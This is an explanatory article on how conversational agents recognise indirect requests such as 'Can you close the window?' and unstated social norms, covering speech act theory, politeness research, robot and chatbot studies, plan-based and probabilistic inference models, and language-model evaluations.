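# How Conversational Agents Infer Indirect Requests and Unstated Social Norms

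## What indirect requests and unstated norms are

Conversational agents are programs and machines that people address in ordinary language, such as chatbots, voice assistants and household robots. Suppose someone asks a household robot, "Can you close the window?", and it answers "Yes" but doesn't move. The answer is true and fits the grammar of the question, but the speaker wanted the window closed. The robot missed an indirect request, which is an utterance that asks for an action but is literally a question or a statement. It arguably also missed people's expectation that a helper will do a small favour when it takes almost no effort. Expectations like this are social norms, and most of them stay unstated until somebody breaks one.

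Scholars of pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context, have worked on indirect requests since the 1970s. Much of what engineers now try to build relies on distinctions from that period.

### How a question can be a request

The literal meaning of an utterance is what its words and grammar express before the listener considers who is speaking, to whom, and why. Taken literally, "Can you close the window?" is a question about ability. In lectures published in 1962 as *How to Do Things with Words*, the philosopher J. L. Austin drew attention to the actions people perform by speaking, such as asking, ordering, warning, and promising. These actions are called speech acts, and the words alone often don't show which one the speaker is performing. *Speech Acts*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which a manager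 could say as a prediction or as an order.

Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) treats talk as a cooperative undertaking in which speakers try to be informative enough, truthful, relevant and clear. A listener who assumes this can work out the purpose of a remark that seems pointless. "It's cold in here" gives someone in the same cold room no new information, so a listener who assumes the speaker is cooperating will look for another purpose, and getting the window closed is a likely one. What a speaker conveys beyond the literal meaning in this way is called an implicature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, Grice was the first to notice how widespread implicature is and the first to analyse it.

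The test of an implicature is that the speaker can withdraw it without contradiction. "It's cold in here, but leave the window open, the smoke has to clear" is coherent, and so is "Can you close the window? I don't mean now, I'm wondering whether the catch still works." In both cases, the speaker withdraws an implied request to close the window. A direct request can't be withdrawn this way, so "Close the window, and I'm not asking you to close it" makes no sense.

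Grice's general account doesn't explain why a question about ability, as in the robot's case, can serve as a request. John Searle's *Indirect speech acts* (1975) explains this through the conditions that a speech act must meet to succeed. *Indirectness* (Ruytenbeek, 2024), a survey of the literature, describes the ones that matter for requests. The listener must be able to do the thing (Searle's preparatory condition), the content must be a future act by the listener (the propositional content condition), and the speaker must want it done (the sincerity condition). A speaker can make a request by bringing up any of these. "Can you shut the door?" raises the listener's ability, "You will shut the door" states the future act, and "I would like you to shut the door" states the wish.

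The listener then reasons roughly as follows. The speaker has asked whether I can shut the door. We both know that I can, so the question has no point as a question. But the speaker is presumably being cooperative, and asking me to shut the door only makes sense if I can shut it. So the speaker is probably asking me to shut it. Searle offered this as a rational reconstruction and did not claim that people go through these steps in their heads. Ruytenbeek takes the experimental evidence to suggest that listeners often understand stock phrasings as requests without first interpreting them as questions.

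The same reasoning explains what is wrong with a bare "Yes". In *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* (1979), the psychologist Herbert Clark studied replies to indirect requests by having callers telephone 950 local merchants with ordinary questions. He describes the meanings of an indirect request as a chain from the literal question to the request, and proposes that a cooperative reply must deal at least with the request. "It's six" is a complete answer to "Can you tell me what time it is?", because telling the time implies being able to. "Yes, I can" doesn't give the time, and suggests that the listener either misunderstood or is being difficult.

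The literal question still matters. Clark cites a count in which 31 of 61 students on a Los Angeles campus, asked whether they could tell the time, answered both the literal question and the request ("Yes, it's six"), and people judge such two-part replies more polite. One exception, from Briggs and Scheutz's *Strategies and Mechanisms to Enable Dialogue Agents to Respond Appropriately*, is "Would you mind getting off my foot?", where the speaker wants the foot free and a spoken "No, I don't mind" adds nothing. The robot at the window could likewise have said nothing, provided it closed the window.

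### Stock forms and hints

"Can you close the window?" and "It's cold in here" can both be requests to close the window, but the second leaves more for the listener to infer. The first is a conventional indirect request because it uses a standard form for asking and names the action. The second is a non-conventional indirect request because it names no action and only the context reveals it as a request. The speaker might want the window closed, the heating turned on or a blanket, or might just be commenting on the temperature. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the home: "It's dark in here" is a request to turn on the lamp when someone settles down to work in the evening, but a request to open the curtains when the same person says it in the early morning.

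Non-conventional requests can also be questions. A customer who asks a shopkeeper whether a bottle of bourbon costs more than a certain amount may well want to know the price, so just answering "No" would be irritating.

The border between conventional and unconventional indirect requests is not sharp. Clark points out that "Can you pass the salt?" is highly idiomatic, "Are you able to pass the salt?" is less so, and a legalistic question about whether the listener currently has this ability is not idiomatic at all, though all three ask about the same condition. Ruytenbeek would count even "It's cold in here" as conventional, since complaining about something unpleasant is a familiar way of getting somebody to end it. This seems right as a point about strategies of asking, but the older usage, which treats such hints as unconventional, is more useful for building an agent, because a listener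 who recognises that a complaint is a request still has to work out what is being requested.

### Why people don't just say it

Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's *Politeness* (1987) gives the best-known explanation, which is that people phrase requests indirectly to be polite. Its central notion is face, which includes the wish for approval (positive face) and the wish for freedom of action (negative face). A request threatens negative face because it limits what the other person is free to do next, and a bare imperative threatens it most. Indirect phrasing makes it easier to decline. In Clark's example, an unwilling friend who is asked "Can you loan me $100?" can reply "Sorry, I can't" and blame a lack of money, so neither person has to acknowledge a refusal.

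There is decent evidence that wording matters roughly as this theory predicts. For *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues, 2013), five people rated the politeness of each of more than 10,000 requests from Wikipedia editors and users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. On a scale where 0 is the average request and the standard deviation is 0.7, Wikipedia requests with "Could you" or "Would you" scored 0.47, and those with "Can you" or "Will you" scored only 0.09. Requests with "please" in the middle of a sentence scored 0.49, while those with "please" at the start, where it usually introduces an order ("Please do not remove warnings"), scored −0.30.

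Indirect requests are not always polite. "I want you to loan me $100," for example, is indirect by Searle's criterion but rather rude. Ruytenbeek cites several studies in which people did not find the indirect forms more polite than the direct ones, and notes that a very roundabout request can seem less polite because it makes the listener work so hard.

People also have other reasons to hint. Someone who offers a bribe wants to be able to deny it. A remark about the cold can both express displeasure and ask for a remedy. Between friends, leaving things unsaid can be a sign of closeness, because the speaker trusts the listener to understand. An agent that treats every hint as a badly worded command will misread speakers who hinted because they wanted to be able to take it back.

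### Norms and sanctions

A social norm is a shared expectation, stated or not, about what people should do in a situation. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines it more exactly in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). A rule of behaviour is a social norm in a group if enough members know the rule and prefer to follow it on condition that they believe both that enough other people follow it and that enough other people think they ought to follow it and may punish them if they don't. Bicchieri calls the first belief an empirical expectation and the second a normative expectation.

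People follow a norm on the condition that others do too, so those who queue patiently at one counter will push forward at another where nobody queues, without having changed their minds about queuing.

Bicchieri's two expectations, about what people do and about what they think others should do, often differ, and an agent that confuses them will infer the wrong norms. Most passengers on a morning train look at their phones, but no one minds if a passenger stares out of the window instead. Loud phone calls may happen every day on the same train and still bother the other passengers a lot. What people usually do is therefore poor evidence, on its own, of what others expect them to do, so methods for inferring norms from conduct also use bystanders' reactions.

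A sanction is a reaction that marks conduct as unacceptable, such as an open reprimand, mockery, a stare or a pointed silence. Observers learn more from a sanction than from the absence of one, because people let many breaches pass.

Norms help listeners recognize indirect requests. When a diner tells a waiter "I'll have the salad," the sentence is literally a prediction, but it works as a request because of what everyone in a restaurant expects of waiters. It would not be a request if the diner said it to someone at the next table. Clark's account of "This soup needs salt" similarly relies on both people knowing that they are at dinner, that the speaker has just tasted the soup, and that the salt is near the listener. One could add the table manners that make passing the salt the obvious thing to do.

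Indirect requests and unstated norms also meet in complaints. Clark analyzes a parent's question, "Haven't you forgotten to clean your room?" The literal question conveys an assertion that the child has forgotten, which conveys that the parent wants the room clean now, which amounts to a request to clean it. Through the same assertion, the parent also scolds the child for not having done it earlier. The question is therefore both an indirect request and a sanction, and both depend on cleaning the room being the child's job. Mockery can also combine the two, as in Ruytenbeek's example "Could you make any more noise?", addressed to someone who is already making plenty. A listener who takes it as a question about capacity misses a norm, a rebuke and a request for quiet.

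### How often people speak indirectly to machines

People's indirect habits matter much for agents only if they persist when people talk to a machine, which has no face to protect. Briggs, Williams and Scheutz (2017) reported experimental evidence that people tend to phrase instructions to robots indirectly, especially in settings with established social conventions. Some of this evidence came from early data from an experiment that Williams, Thames and colleagues (2018) later published in full in *Thank You for Sharing that Interesting Fact!*, so the two papers should not count as independent confirmation.

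The 2018 experiment used the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden person operates a machine that appears to act by itself. Forty-nine people gave instructions to a small wheeled robot. Some ordered three courses from it in a mock restaurant, where the conventions for ordering are familiar. Others had it knock down three coloured towers of cans, a task with no established conventions. For about half the participants in each setting, the robot carried out indirect requests. For the rest, it took such requests literally. It answered "I'd like a salad" with thanks for an interesting fact and "I'll have a salad" with thanks for an interesting prediction, then asked for the order again.

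Of the 295 utterances that concerned the task, 52% were indirect, and 69% of the participants used at least one. The indirect share was 75% in the restaurant and 16% in the demolition job (the paper's discussion section puts the restaurant figure at 69%). Participants also rated how appropriate forms like "I'll have X" would be on a scale from 1 to 10, and the median was 10 in the restaurant group and 3.5 in the demolition group. The medians were the same when the groups rated how well the robot would understand such a form. This is direct evidence that a norm can turn a prediction into an order.

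Participants who faced the literal-minded robot needed a median of six utterances to finish, compared with four for the others. One diner asked for water about ten times, politely and in almost as many different ways, before trying "My order is water", and then ordered everything else in the same stilted form. The diner's change of phrasing is evidence against the conclusion that people cannot help being indirect. Williams and colleagues concede that participants might have avoided indirect requests if someone had told them at the start what the robot could understand.

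They also estimate that a robot that can't understand indirect requests would misunderstand, on average, up to 46% of what each participant says to it. They compare this with the 6.9% word error rate of speech recognition at the time, which many already considered too high. The comparison is striking but slightly overstates the problem. Nearly all the forms the experimenters had prepared for, like "Could you X?" and "I need you to X", name the thing wanted, and a short list of patterns would catch most of them. The figure gives almost no indication of how often people give a robot hints like "It's cold in here".

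Studies of other robots broadly agree. Coelho (2026) had native German speakers assemble an IKEA shelf with either a human partner or a robotic arm. The speakers gave the arm more outright commands and more conventional indirect requests, and kept subtler softening for the human. Zhang, Ratnayake and colleagues (2025), in *Can you pass that tool?*, ran an experiment with 36 people and three tabletop tasks. Participants trusted a robot more, and thought the team performed better, when the robot understood indirect requests, though interviews suggested that the benefit depends on the task.

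*Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner, 2026) analysed 30 typed chats in which native English speakers followed a recipe with help from a hidden human posing as an assistant, who answered only when asked. A linguist labelled every request. Some were conventional indirect requests ("Can you show me..."), and some were hints phrased as statements, such as "I'm ready to start", which was meant as a request for the first step. Only six were full direct commands, but many of the others were also literal, including fragments like "Next step" and plain questions like "When do I add the stock?"

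The participants also differed greatly. Elsweiler and colleagues sorted the 30 people into four groups by their habits. The largest group, with 16 people, mostly typed things like "next" and rarely said thanks. Seven were polite and used indirect requests and hints fairly regularly, six mainly asked interested questions, and one was very courteous and even apologised to the assistant. With so few people, these proportions are rough at best, but they suggest that an average rate of indirectness may describe hardly anyone.

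*How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) has the largest count, comparing 1,000 English prompts to ChatGPT from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from conversations that users had chosen to share publicly. By their criteria, indirect forms rose from 34.3% to 41.7% of all requests for information or action. They read this as a sign that users now trust the system to work out what they want, since politeness can hardly explain the rise when words like "please" fell from 16.2% to 10.9% of requests over the same period.

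Their category is wider than the usual one, though, because it includes sentence fragments and text pasted in without any instruction. These account for the whole increase, rising from about 8% of requests to 17%. Statements ("I need this song translated") and "Can you" questions together made up 26% of requests in 2023 and 25% in 2025, and the number of "Can you" questions fell from 83 to 51. Šekrst and Karlić acknowledge that the user population also changed between the two years, so newcomers may account for some of the shift. Still, it seems clear that users increasingly leave the action unnamed, as the share of task requests that did so rose from 37.1% to 52.0%.

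## Working out the request behind an indirect utterance

A listener has to recognize an indirect request as a request and, if it is a hint like "It's cold in here", also work out what the speaker wants done. Builders of conversational agents have tried three main methods: matching the utterance's form to stored patterns, reconstructing the speaker's plan, and calculating how likely the speaker would be to choose these words with and without a request in mind. Language models now do much of this work, but the older systems make explicit what a listener needs to know, which a language model's answer usually doesn't.

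### Stored patterns

The simplest method is to list the forms people use for asking and the request each one usually makes. The linguists David Gordon and George Lakoff proposed rules of this kind in 1975. According to *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (Perrault and Allen, 1980), the rules rest on conditions like Searle's, and add that the listener is willing to do the act and would not do it unasked. Under these rules, a speaker can make a request by stating their wish or by asking whether one of the conditions on the listener holds.

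The robot architecture that Briggs and Scheutz describe in their work on replies to indirect requests uses rules of the form

$$[[U]]_C := \langle B_{lit}, B_{int}, \theta \rangle$$

Here $U$ is a form of utterance, $C$ is the context, $B_{lit}$ and $B_{int}$ are what the robot should believe given the literal and the intended meaning, and $\theta$ is how much the wording threatens the listener's face. In the rule for "Can you stop?", the literal meaning is that the speaker wants to know whether the robot is able to stop, and the intended meaning is that the speaker wants it to stop. Because the rule keeps both, the robot can say "Yes" and then stop, as it did in the demonstration. For "Would you mind...?", a rule can use the request as both the literal and the intended meaning, so that the robot doesn't report whether it minds.

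Rules like these are fast and predictable, and they suit conventional indirect requests well. They go wrong when a stock form is meant literally. Sarathy, Tsuetaki and colleagues (2020), in *Reasoning Requirements for Indirect Speech Act Interpretation*, give the example of a caregiver who asks a physically disabled person "Can you open the door?" to find out whether they can. Rules also miss forms that nobody has listed, such as "Is the salt near you?" A builder can always add another rule, but Perrault and Allen object that such a list doesn't explain why "I want the salt" can be a request and "Do I want the salt?" can't. Without an explanation, it is hard to tell which rules are still missing.

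Hints are harder to interpret. The "Can you X?" rule takes the requested action from the sentence, but "It's cold in here" doesn't name one. A rule that always treated this sentence as a request to close the window would fail whenever the window was already closed.

The builder has to write every form, its meaning and the contexts in which it applies. Language models have made most of that work unnecessary for the conventional forms, because their training text is full of people asking "Can you...?" and getting what they wanted. Sarathy and colleagues observed in 2020 that statistical classifiers had in effect already learned these forms. In their view, the classifiers had not learned how the situation can change the meaning of the same words, because the training data recorded little about it.

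### Reconstructing the speaker's plan

Perrault and Allen start from the fact that helpful people act on others' goals without being asked. A shop clerk who hears "Where are the steaks?" may reply "How many do you want?", having inferred that the customer wants steaks and decided to fetch them. Speaking is a kind of action, so if people can infer goals from actions, they can also infer them from utterances.

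The method uses techniques from automated planning. Each action has effects and preconditions that must hold before it can succeed. Some actions also have a body, which is a goal to reach while performing the action. For example, passing the salt requires having it, and the effect is that someone else has it. Reaching the salt requires being near it, and the effect is having it. The intended effect of a request is that the listener wants to do the requested action. Its body is that the listener believes the speaker wants the action done.

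A planner works backwards from a goal to the actions that would achieve it. A listener can run the process the other way, from an observed action to the likely goal, with rules like these:

- **Action-effect:** if the speaker wants an action done, the speaker plausibly wants its effect.
- **Precondition-action:** if the speaker wants a precondition of an action to hold, the speaker plausibly wants the action done.
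- **Know-positive:** if the speaker wants to know whether something is true, the speaker may want it to be true. (A matching know-negative rule says that the speaker may want it to be false.)
- **Body-action:** if the speaker wants to achieve the body of an action, the speaker is plausibly performing that action.

None of these is logically valid. They only propose candidates, which the program then rates. For "Can you reach the salt?", the chain runs as follows:

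1. The speaker has asked the listener to say whether the listener can reach the salt.
2. The speaker therefore wants the listener to recognise that the speaker wants an answer (action-effect).
3. An answer would let the speaker know whether the listener can reach the salt, so the speaker wants to know this (action-effect).
4. The speaker wants the listener to be able to reach the salt (know-positive).
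5. Being able to reach it is a precondition of reaching it, so the speaker wants the listener to reach it (precondition-action).
6. The effect of reaching the salt is having it, so the speaker wants the listener to have it (action-effect).
7. Having the salt is a precondition of passing it, so the speaker wants the listener to pass it (precondition-action).
8. Getting the listener to recognise this wish is the body of a request, so the speaker has requested the salt (body-action).

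From step 3 to step 7, the listener concludes both that the speaker has these wants and that the speaker meant the listener to recognise them. The second conclusion separates a request from a lucky guess by a helpful clerk, since the customer may have intended to fetch the steaks alone. Perrault and Allen's program gives priority to inferences about what the speaker meant the listener to recognise. It drops them when several incompatible ones are possible, because the speaker could not have counted on the listener to pick the right one. The program therefore treats "Do you believe that the train is late?" as a plain question, because the speaker might want the listener either to believe it or not to believe it.

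The ratings also determine whether the listener stops at the literal question. A plan's rating drops if its preconditions are false or its effects already hold. When both people can see the salt next to the listener's plate, the speaker already knows the answer, so a plan that only obtains the answer rates badly. But if an employer tells a room of applicants "I want to know how many people here can write a sort/merge program" and then asks one of them "Can you write a sort/merge?", the literal question fits a goal the applicant already expects, so the applicant doesn't take it as a request to write the program.

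The same few rules handle "Is the salt near you?" and "I want the salt" without a separate entry for each. With one addition, they also handle "John asked me to ask you to leave", which can be a request to leave or just a report. Allen implemented the method in a program that acted as an information clerk at a railway station, and it handled all the examples in the paper. This shows that the rules work together, but not how often they would interpret real travellers correctly.

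Somebody has to enter the knowledge this approach needs by hand. For "It's cold in here", a builder would have to specify that open windows let in cold air, that closing one warms the room and that people usually prefer to be warm. Similar facts about heaters and blankets would also support other requests, so the program would need more facts to choose between them. A railway clerk is a convenient case because travellers want only a few things from a clerk.

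### The trouble with starting from the literal meaning

Because the chain of inference starts from the literal question, two wordings of the same question lead to the same result. "Are you able to reach the salt?" is interpreted as a request just as readily as "Can you reach the salt?", although people seldom use it as one. Perrault and Allen admitted this and saw no obvious way to fix it while keeping the ratings independent of grammar.

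James Allen later rejected the starting assumption that sentences have a single literal meaning from which listeners derive the rest. In *Using Structural Constraints for Speech Act Interpretation*, Allen and Hinkelman (1989) point, like Clark, to differences between paraphrases: "Can you lift that rock?" may well be a request to lift it, but "Tell me whether you are able to lift the rock" is definitely not. Indirect forms also vary more between languages than they should if listeners relied on general reasoning alone. Allen and Hinkelman cite Searle's report that a word-for-word Czech version of "Can you open the door?" doesn't readily work as a request, while the Hebrew for "You want to hang up my coat" is a common way of asking.

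In their system, each feature of a sentence contributes a set of possible readings, and the program combines the sets. The question form of "Can you lift that rock?" suggests a question but allows any speech act. The words "can you" suggest a request and also allow anything. Together they give

$$\{\text{question},\ \text{request},\ \text{any speech act}\}$$

with the two specific readings tried first. Adding "please" limits the options to attempts to get the listener to do something, other than commands, so the question drops out and the request stays. "Are you able to lift that rock?" never gets the request as a suggestion, although the program can still arrive at it if the question makes no sense in context.

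The program then checks each suggested reading against the situation. For example, "I quit!" could be a resignation or a piece of news. It can't be a resignation if the speaker is talking to a friend who isn't their employer, and it can't be news to a boss who already knows that the resignation is coming. The program uses the more computationally demanding reasoning about plans only if this check leaves no reading or more than one.

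This seems a clear improvement for conventional indirect requests. But Allen and Hinkelman point out that the suggestions have no weights, so for both "Can you open the door?" and "Can you eat three pizzas in ten minutes?", neither the request nor the question interpretation is preferred at first. The method changes little for non-conventional requests. Their example of one that still needs general reasoning is "It's cold in here", said as a request to close a car window.

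### Duties, roles and what the speaker believes

Perrault and Allen's planner also includes an implausible step, "cause to want", in which the listener adopts whatever goal the speaker has. Briggs and Scheutz (2013), in *A Hybrid Architectural Approach to Understanding and Appropriately Generating Indirect Speech Acts*, replace this step with specific obligations. One of their planning rules encodes the social norm that a janitor will want to sweep a place if they believe their supervisor wants it swept.

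Suppose a robot needs Bob to help sweep a floor, and Alice is Bob's supervisor. If the robot is only Bob's co-worker, Bob has no duty to help it, so the planner looks for a duty that does apply and produces the hint "Alice wants the floor swept." If the robot is Bob's manager, it can ask him itself, with "Can you sweep the floor?" in a workplace that values politeness or "Sweep the floor" in one that values directness.

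The hybrid system uses pattern rules for the stock forms and the planner for the rest. The planner can also interpret indirect answers. If the robot asks Bob whether he knows where the mailroom is and he says "Follow me", the answer doesn't fit the plan the robot was pursuing. The robot searches its other plans for reaching the mailroom, finds one in which Bob leads the way, and follows him. If no plan includes what Bob did, the robot should conclude that Bob misunderstood its goal.

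Briggs and Scheutz tested the answers in a simulation where a second robot played Bob, without running the full language system. Their demonstrations cover producing a hint and interpreting an indirect answer, but not recognising someone else's hint as a request. The rule about sweeping also covers only sweeping, so any other duty would need its own rule.

Sarathy and colleagues tried to state more generally what a listener must establish before treating "Can you do A?" as a request. The speaker must want the listener to do A, and must believe that the listener is able, willing and obliged to do it. The listener can't observe any of this directly, so must infer it from the task, the two people's roles, what they have said and done so far, and who and what is present. The listener takes the question literally unless there is evidence against that reading, and needs positive evidence to treat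 it as a request. In one worked dialogue, a leader directs a follower who is arranging objects. The leader asks "Can you grab the box?" after seeing the follower grab a box, and so already knows that the follower can do it. The task also calls for the action, and leaders delegate, so the question is a request.

To find out which details matter, the researchers searched more than 15,000 utterances, from over 50 hours of recordings of people working on tasks, for pairs with nearly the same wording in which only one utterance was an indirect request. They found 20 pairs and refined their rules until they covered all of them, so the complete coverage they report doesn't show how well the rules would work on new cases. The small number of pairs may mean that wording usually determines whether an utterance is an indirect request in this sort of talk, which would support using stored patterns, or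 it may just mean that such pairs are hard to find by hand.

Language models have largely removed the need to enter facts about windows, salt and janitors one at a time. But they don't by themselves provide a chain of reasoning that people can inspect, which Sarathy and colleagues give as a reason for keeping explicit rules. If a system with explicit rules misreads a request, its builder can check whether the error came from the evidence about the situation, a general rule or one of the four preconditions.

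### Asking why the speaker chose these words

The Rational Speech Act framework also works backwards from words to reasons, but it uses probabilities where the planner uses ratings. Achimova, Franke and Butz (2025), in *The alignment model of indirect communication*, give the basic version. It begins with an imaginary literal listener $L_0$, who hears an utterance $u$ and considers every state of the world $s$ in which $u$ is true:

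$$P_{L_0}(s \mid u) \propto f(u,s)$$

In the simplest case, $f(u,s)$ is 1 if $u$ is true in $s$ and 0 if it is false. The speaker $S_1$ favours utterances that would lead this literal listener to the right state:

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha \log P_{L_0}(s \mid u)\big)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how consistently the speaker picks the most informative option. The pragmatic listener $L$ then applies Bayes' rule, weighing how likely the speaker was to say $u$ in each state against how likely the state was to begin with:

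$$P_{L}(s \mid u) \propto P_{S_1}(u \mid s)\,P(s)$$

Achimova and colleagues illustrate this with a speaker who says "red" when the objects are a blue cloud, a red cloud and a red circle. A literal listener considers the two red objects equally likely, but a pragmatic listener notices that "circle" would have singled out the circle. With $\alpha = 1$ and all objects initially equally likely, a speaker who means the circle says "red" a third of the time, and one who means the red cloud says it half the time. The listener therefore gives the red cloud a probability of 0.6. With $\alpha = 4$, this rises to about 0.89, because a more consistent speaker would rarely call the circle "red".

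### "It's cold in here" in numbers

For a hint, the states of interest are that the speaker is asking for something and that the speaker is not. All the numbers in this example are invented. Say that a guest in a living room wants something done about the temperature with probability 0.3, before saying anything. A guest who does would remark "It's cold in here" with probability 0.4, and one who doesn't would say it with probability 0.1. Then

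$$P(\text{request} \mid \text{remark}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.4}{0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.12}{0.19} \approx 0.63$$

The remark has roughly doubled the probability of a request. Changing the situation changes the answer, although the words stay the same:

| Situation (invented numbers) | Request likely beforehand | Remark if request meant | Remark if not | Request likely afterwards |
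|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest in a living room | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| The host is sitting by a wide-open window in January | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| The speaker is on the phone from another city | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Two people are viewing a flat and commenting on every room | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| The speaker nearly always gives orders outright | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

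The open window and the phone call change only how likely a request was before the speaker said anything. In the flat, the remark is not evidence either way, because people viewing a flat mention the cold whether or not they want anything done. From a speaker who habitually gives orders, the remark is evidence against a request. A good listener therefore needs to know something about the speaker as well as the room. Even 0.86 is only the probability that the speaker wants something, and the listener would still have to divide it among the possible remedies.

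The basic speaker equation can't produce figures like 0.4 and 0.1. Suppose the only possible utterances are "Close the window", which fits only a speaker who wants it closed, and "It's cold in here", which is true either way. With $\alpha = 1$, a speaker who wants the window closed and cares only about being informative makes the remark a third of the time, just as with the red circle. A speaker who doesn't want it closed always makes the remark. Hearing it therefore lowers the probability of a request from 0.3 to 0.125, because the listener in effect reasons that anybody who wanted the window closed would have said so.

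Adding a social penalty for the blunt command brings the figure back towards 0.3, but never above it in this small example. To exceed 0.3, the model also needs some reason why a person who wants a window closed would mention the temperature, which is the same knowledge about windows and warmth that the planner needed.

### Adding politeness to the speaker

Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, give the social side of the calculation a precise form. Their speaker chooses the words $w$ with the highest total utility, or at least tends to:

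$$U_{total} = \omega_{inf}\,U_{inf} + \omega_{soc}\,U_{soc} + \omega_{pres}\,U_{pres} - C(w)$$

The informational term, $U_{inf} = \ln P_{L_1}(s \mid w)$, is high when the listener $L_1$ is likely to infer the true state. The social term, $U_{soc} = \mathbb{E}_{P_{L_1}(s \mid w)}[V(s)]$, is how pleasant the listener is expected to find the state they infer, whether or not it is true. The self-presentational term, $U_{pres} = \ln P_{L_1}(\varphi \mid w)$, is high when the listener is likely to believe that the speaker has a particular mix $\varphi$ of honesty and kindness. $C(w)$ penalizes longer utterances, and the weights $\omega$ set how much each goal matters.

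The self-presentational term requires a listener who wonders whether the speaker was just being nice. This listener infers the state and the speaker's motives together:

$$P_{L_1}(s,\varphi \mid w) \propto P_{S_1}(w \mid s,\varphi)\,P(s)\,P(\varphi)$$

In the experiment, 202 people read about characters such as Bob, who had recited a poem and asked Ann how it was. Ann's true opinion ranged from zero to three hearts, and her aim was to be informative, kind or both. Participants chose her reply from eight options, made by combining "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". When Ann thought the poem was bad and wanted to be both informative and kind, people tended to choose replies like "It wasn't terrible". The full model accounted for 97% of the variance in the choices, compared with 96% without the social term and 92% without the self-presentational one. A comparison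 that penalises extra flexibility favoured the full model by a factor of at least 50,000, and only the full model reproduced the strong preference for negated replies.

Yoon and colleagues fitted the weights to these same choices, separately for each of Ann's aims, so the model doesn't predict how polite someone will be in a new situation. Lumer and Buschmeier (2022) worked on this gap for German in *Modeling Social Influences on Indirectness in a Rational Speech Act Approach* by tying the weights to the relationship between speaker and hearer. Yoon and colleagues' experiment was also about feedback, not requests. People plausibly hint about the cold for similar reasons, but Yoon and colleagues leave open whether their account extends to forms like "You couldn't possibly tell me the time, could you?"

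The original experiment also offered only eight replies. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, gave the same scenarios to people and language models and let them answer freely. Of the 1,248 responses, 527 judged the performance with an adjective, as the original experiment required, and only 35 of those used negation to be polite. When the models had to pick from the original eight replies, the larger ones came fairly close to people's choices (a correlation of 0.75 for GPT-4o, a 2024 model), though they sometimes softened bad news even when told only to be informative.

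A builder using this framework therefore has to supply the possible states, the utterances the speaker might have chosen, their literal meanings, the prior probabilities and the weights. The list of utterances is the hardest to supply, since people can say anything.

### Language models inside the calculation

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to estimate how likely the speaker's words would be if the speaker had a given plan in mind. A language model is useful for this because it can assign a probability to almost any sentence. It is not used to infer directly what the speaker wants, and the rest of the system resembles plan recognition with probabilities.

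The system assumes that a person with a goal $g$ works out a joint plan $\pi$ for both parties, acts on their own part of it and now and then mentions a few of its important steps. For each possible goal, a planner computes such a plan. The program turns small sets of steps into formal commands, and the language model, after seeing a few examples of commands paired with English sentences, scores how well each command explains what the person said. Leaving out the terms for how the world changes and when the person chooses to speak, the update is

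$$P(g,\pi \mid \text{words, actions}) \propto P(g,\pi)\prod_t P(u_t \mid s_t,\pi)\,P(a^h_t \mid s_t,\pi)$$

where $u_t$ is what the person says at step $t$ and $a^h_t$ is what the person does. The assistant's own actions are deliberately missing from the evidence. If they counted, an assistant that had so far stood still might infer that the person had a goal for which no help was needed. It then picks the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals that are still possible.

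In one household example, a person puts three plates on a table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?" The person doesn't specify a number, but the assistant should infer from the plates that it needs to bring three of each. In a grid-world puzzle, a person asks for "the red key" when there are three red keys, and the assistant works out which one from where the person is heading.

On 30 such puzzles, the system gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 when it used only the words and 0.31 when it used only the actions. The average for human judges was 0.67. A language model that interpreted the instruction literally chose the right help much less often. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 that accepts images, did worst at 0.29, but it received only a single picture and the written rules, while the planner had an exact description of the puzzle. The gap is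 weak evidence about what current models could do.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still had to specify by hand the possible goals (four gems in the puzzles, and between 6 and 12 tasks in the household), the rules of each world and which actions were worth mentioning. The program checks every combination of goal and plan, which they say stops working once there are too many. The instructions they quote also name what the person wants done, as in "Can you pass me the red key?", so the difficulty is working out which key or how many forks. The method doesn't rule out hints, since a language model could also score "It's cold in here" as a way of expressing a plan in which the assistant closes the window. But the planner would still need to be given a window it could close and being warm as a possible goal.

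## How well language models recognise indirect requests

Many developers now let a language model infer what the user wants instead of writing goals and plans by hand. Recent models nearly always recognise "Can you open the window?" as a request. They do worse on hints, where the stronger models often err by finding a meaning that people don't see. The gap between models and people is hard to measure because scores depend a lot on how researchers choose the test items and the right answers.

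### Building a test

A model can do well on a plain list of indirect requests just by learning which sentences are usually requests. To test whether it also considers the situation, researchers keep the utterance the same and change the context. For example, Orsini and Brunato (2025), in *Direct and Indirect Interpretations of Speech Acts*, put the Italian question "Puoi guidare?" ("Can you drive?") into two stories about a couple, Fausto and Margherita, going out to eat. In one story, Fausto is a bit tired when he asks, so he probably wants Margherita to drive. In the other, Margherita has a headache, so he may only want to know whether she is fit to drive. A model that always interprets the question the same way will get one of the stories wrong.

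Natural pairs like this are hard to find. Sarathy and colleagues got only 20 from more than 50 hours of recordings. Test makers therefore usually write the contexts themselves or have a language model write them.

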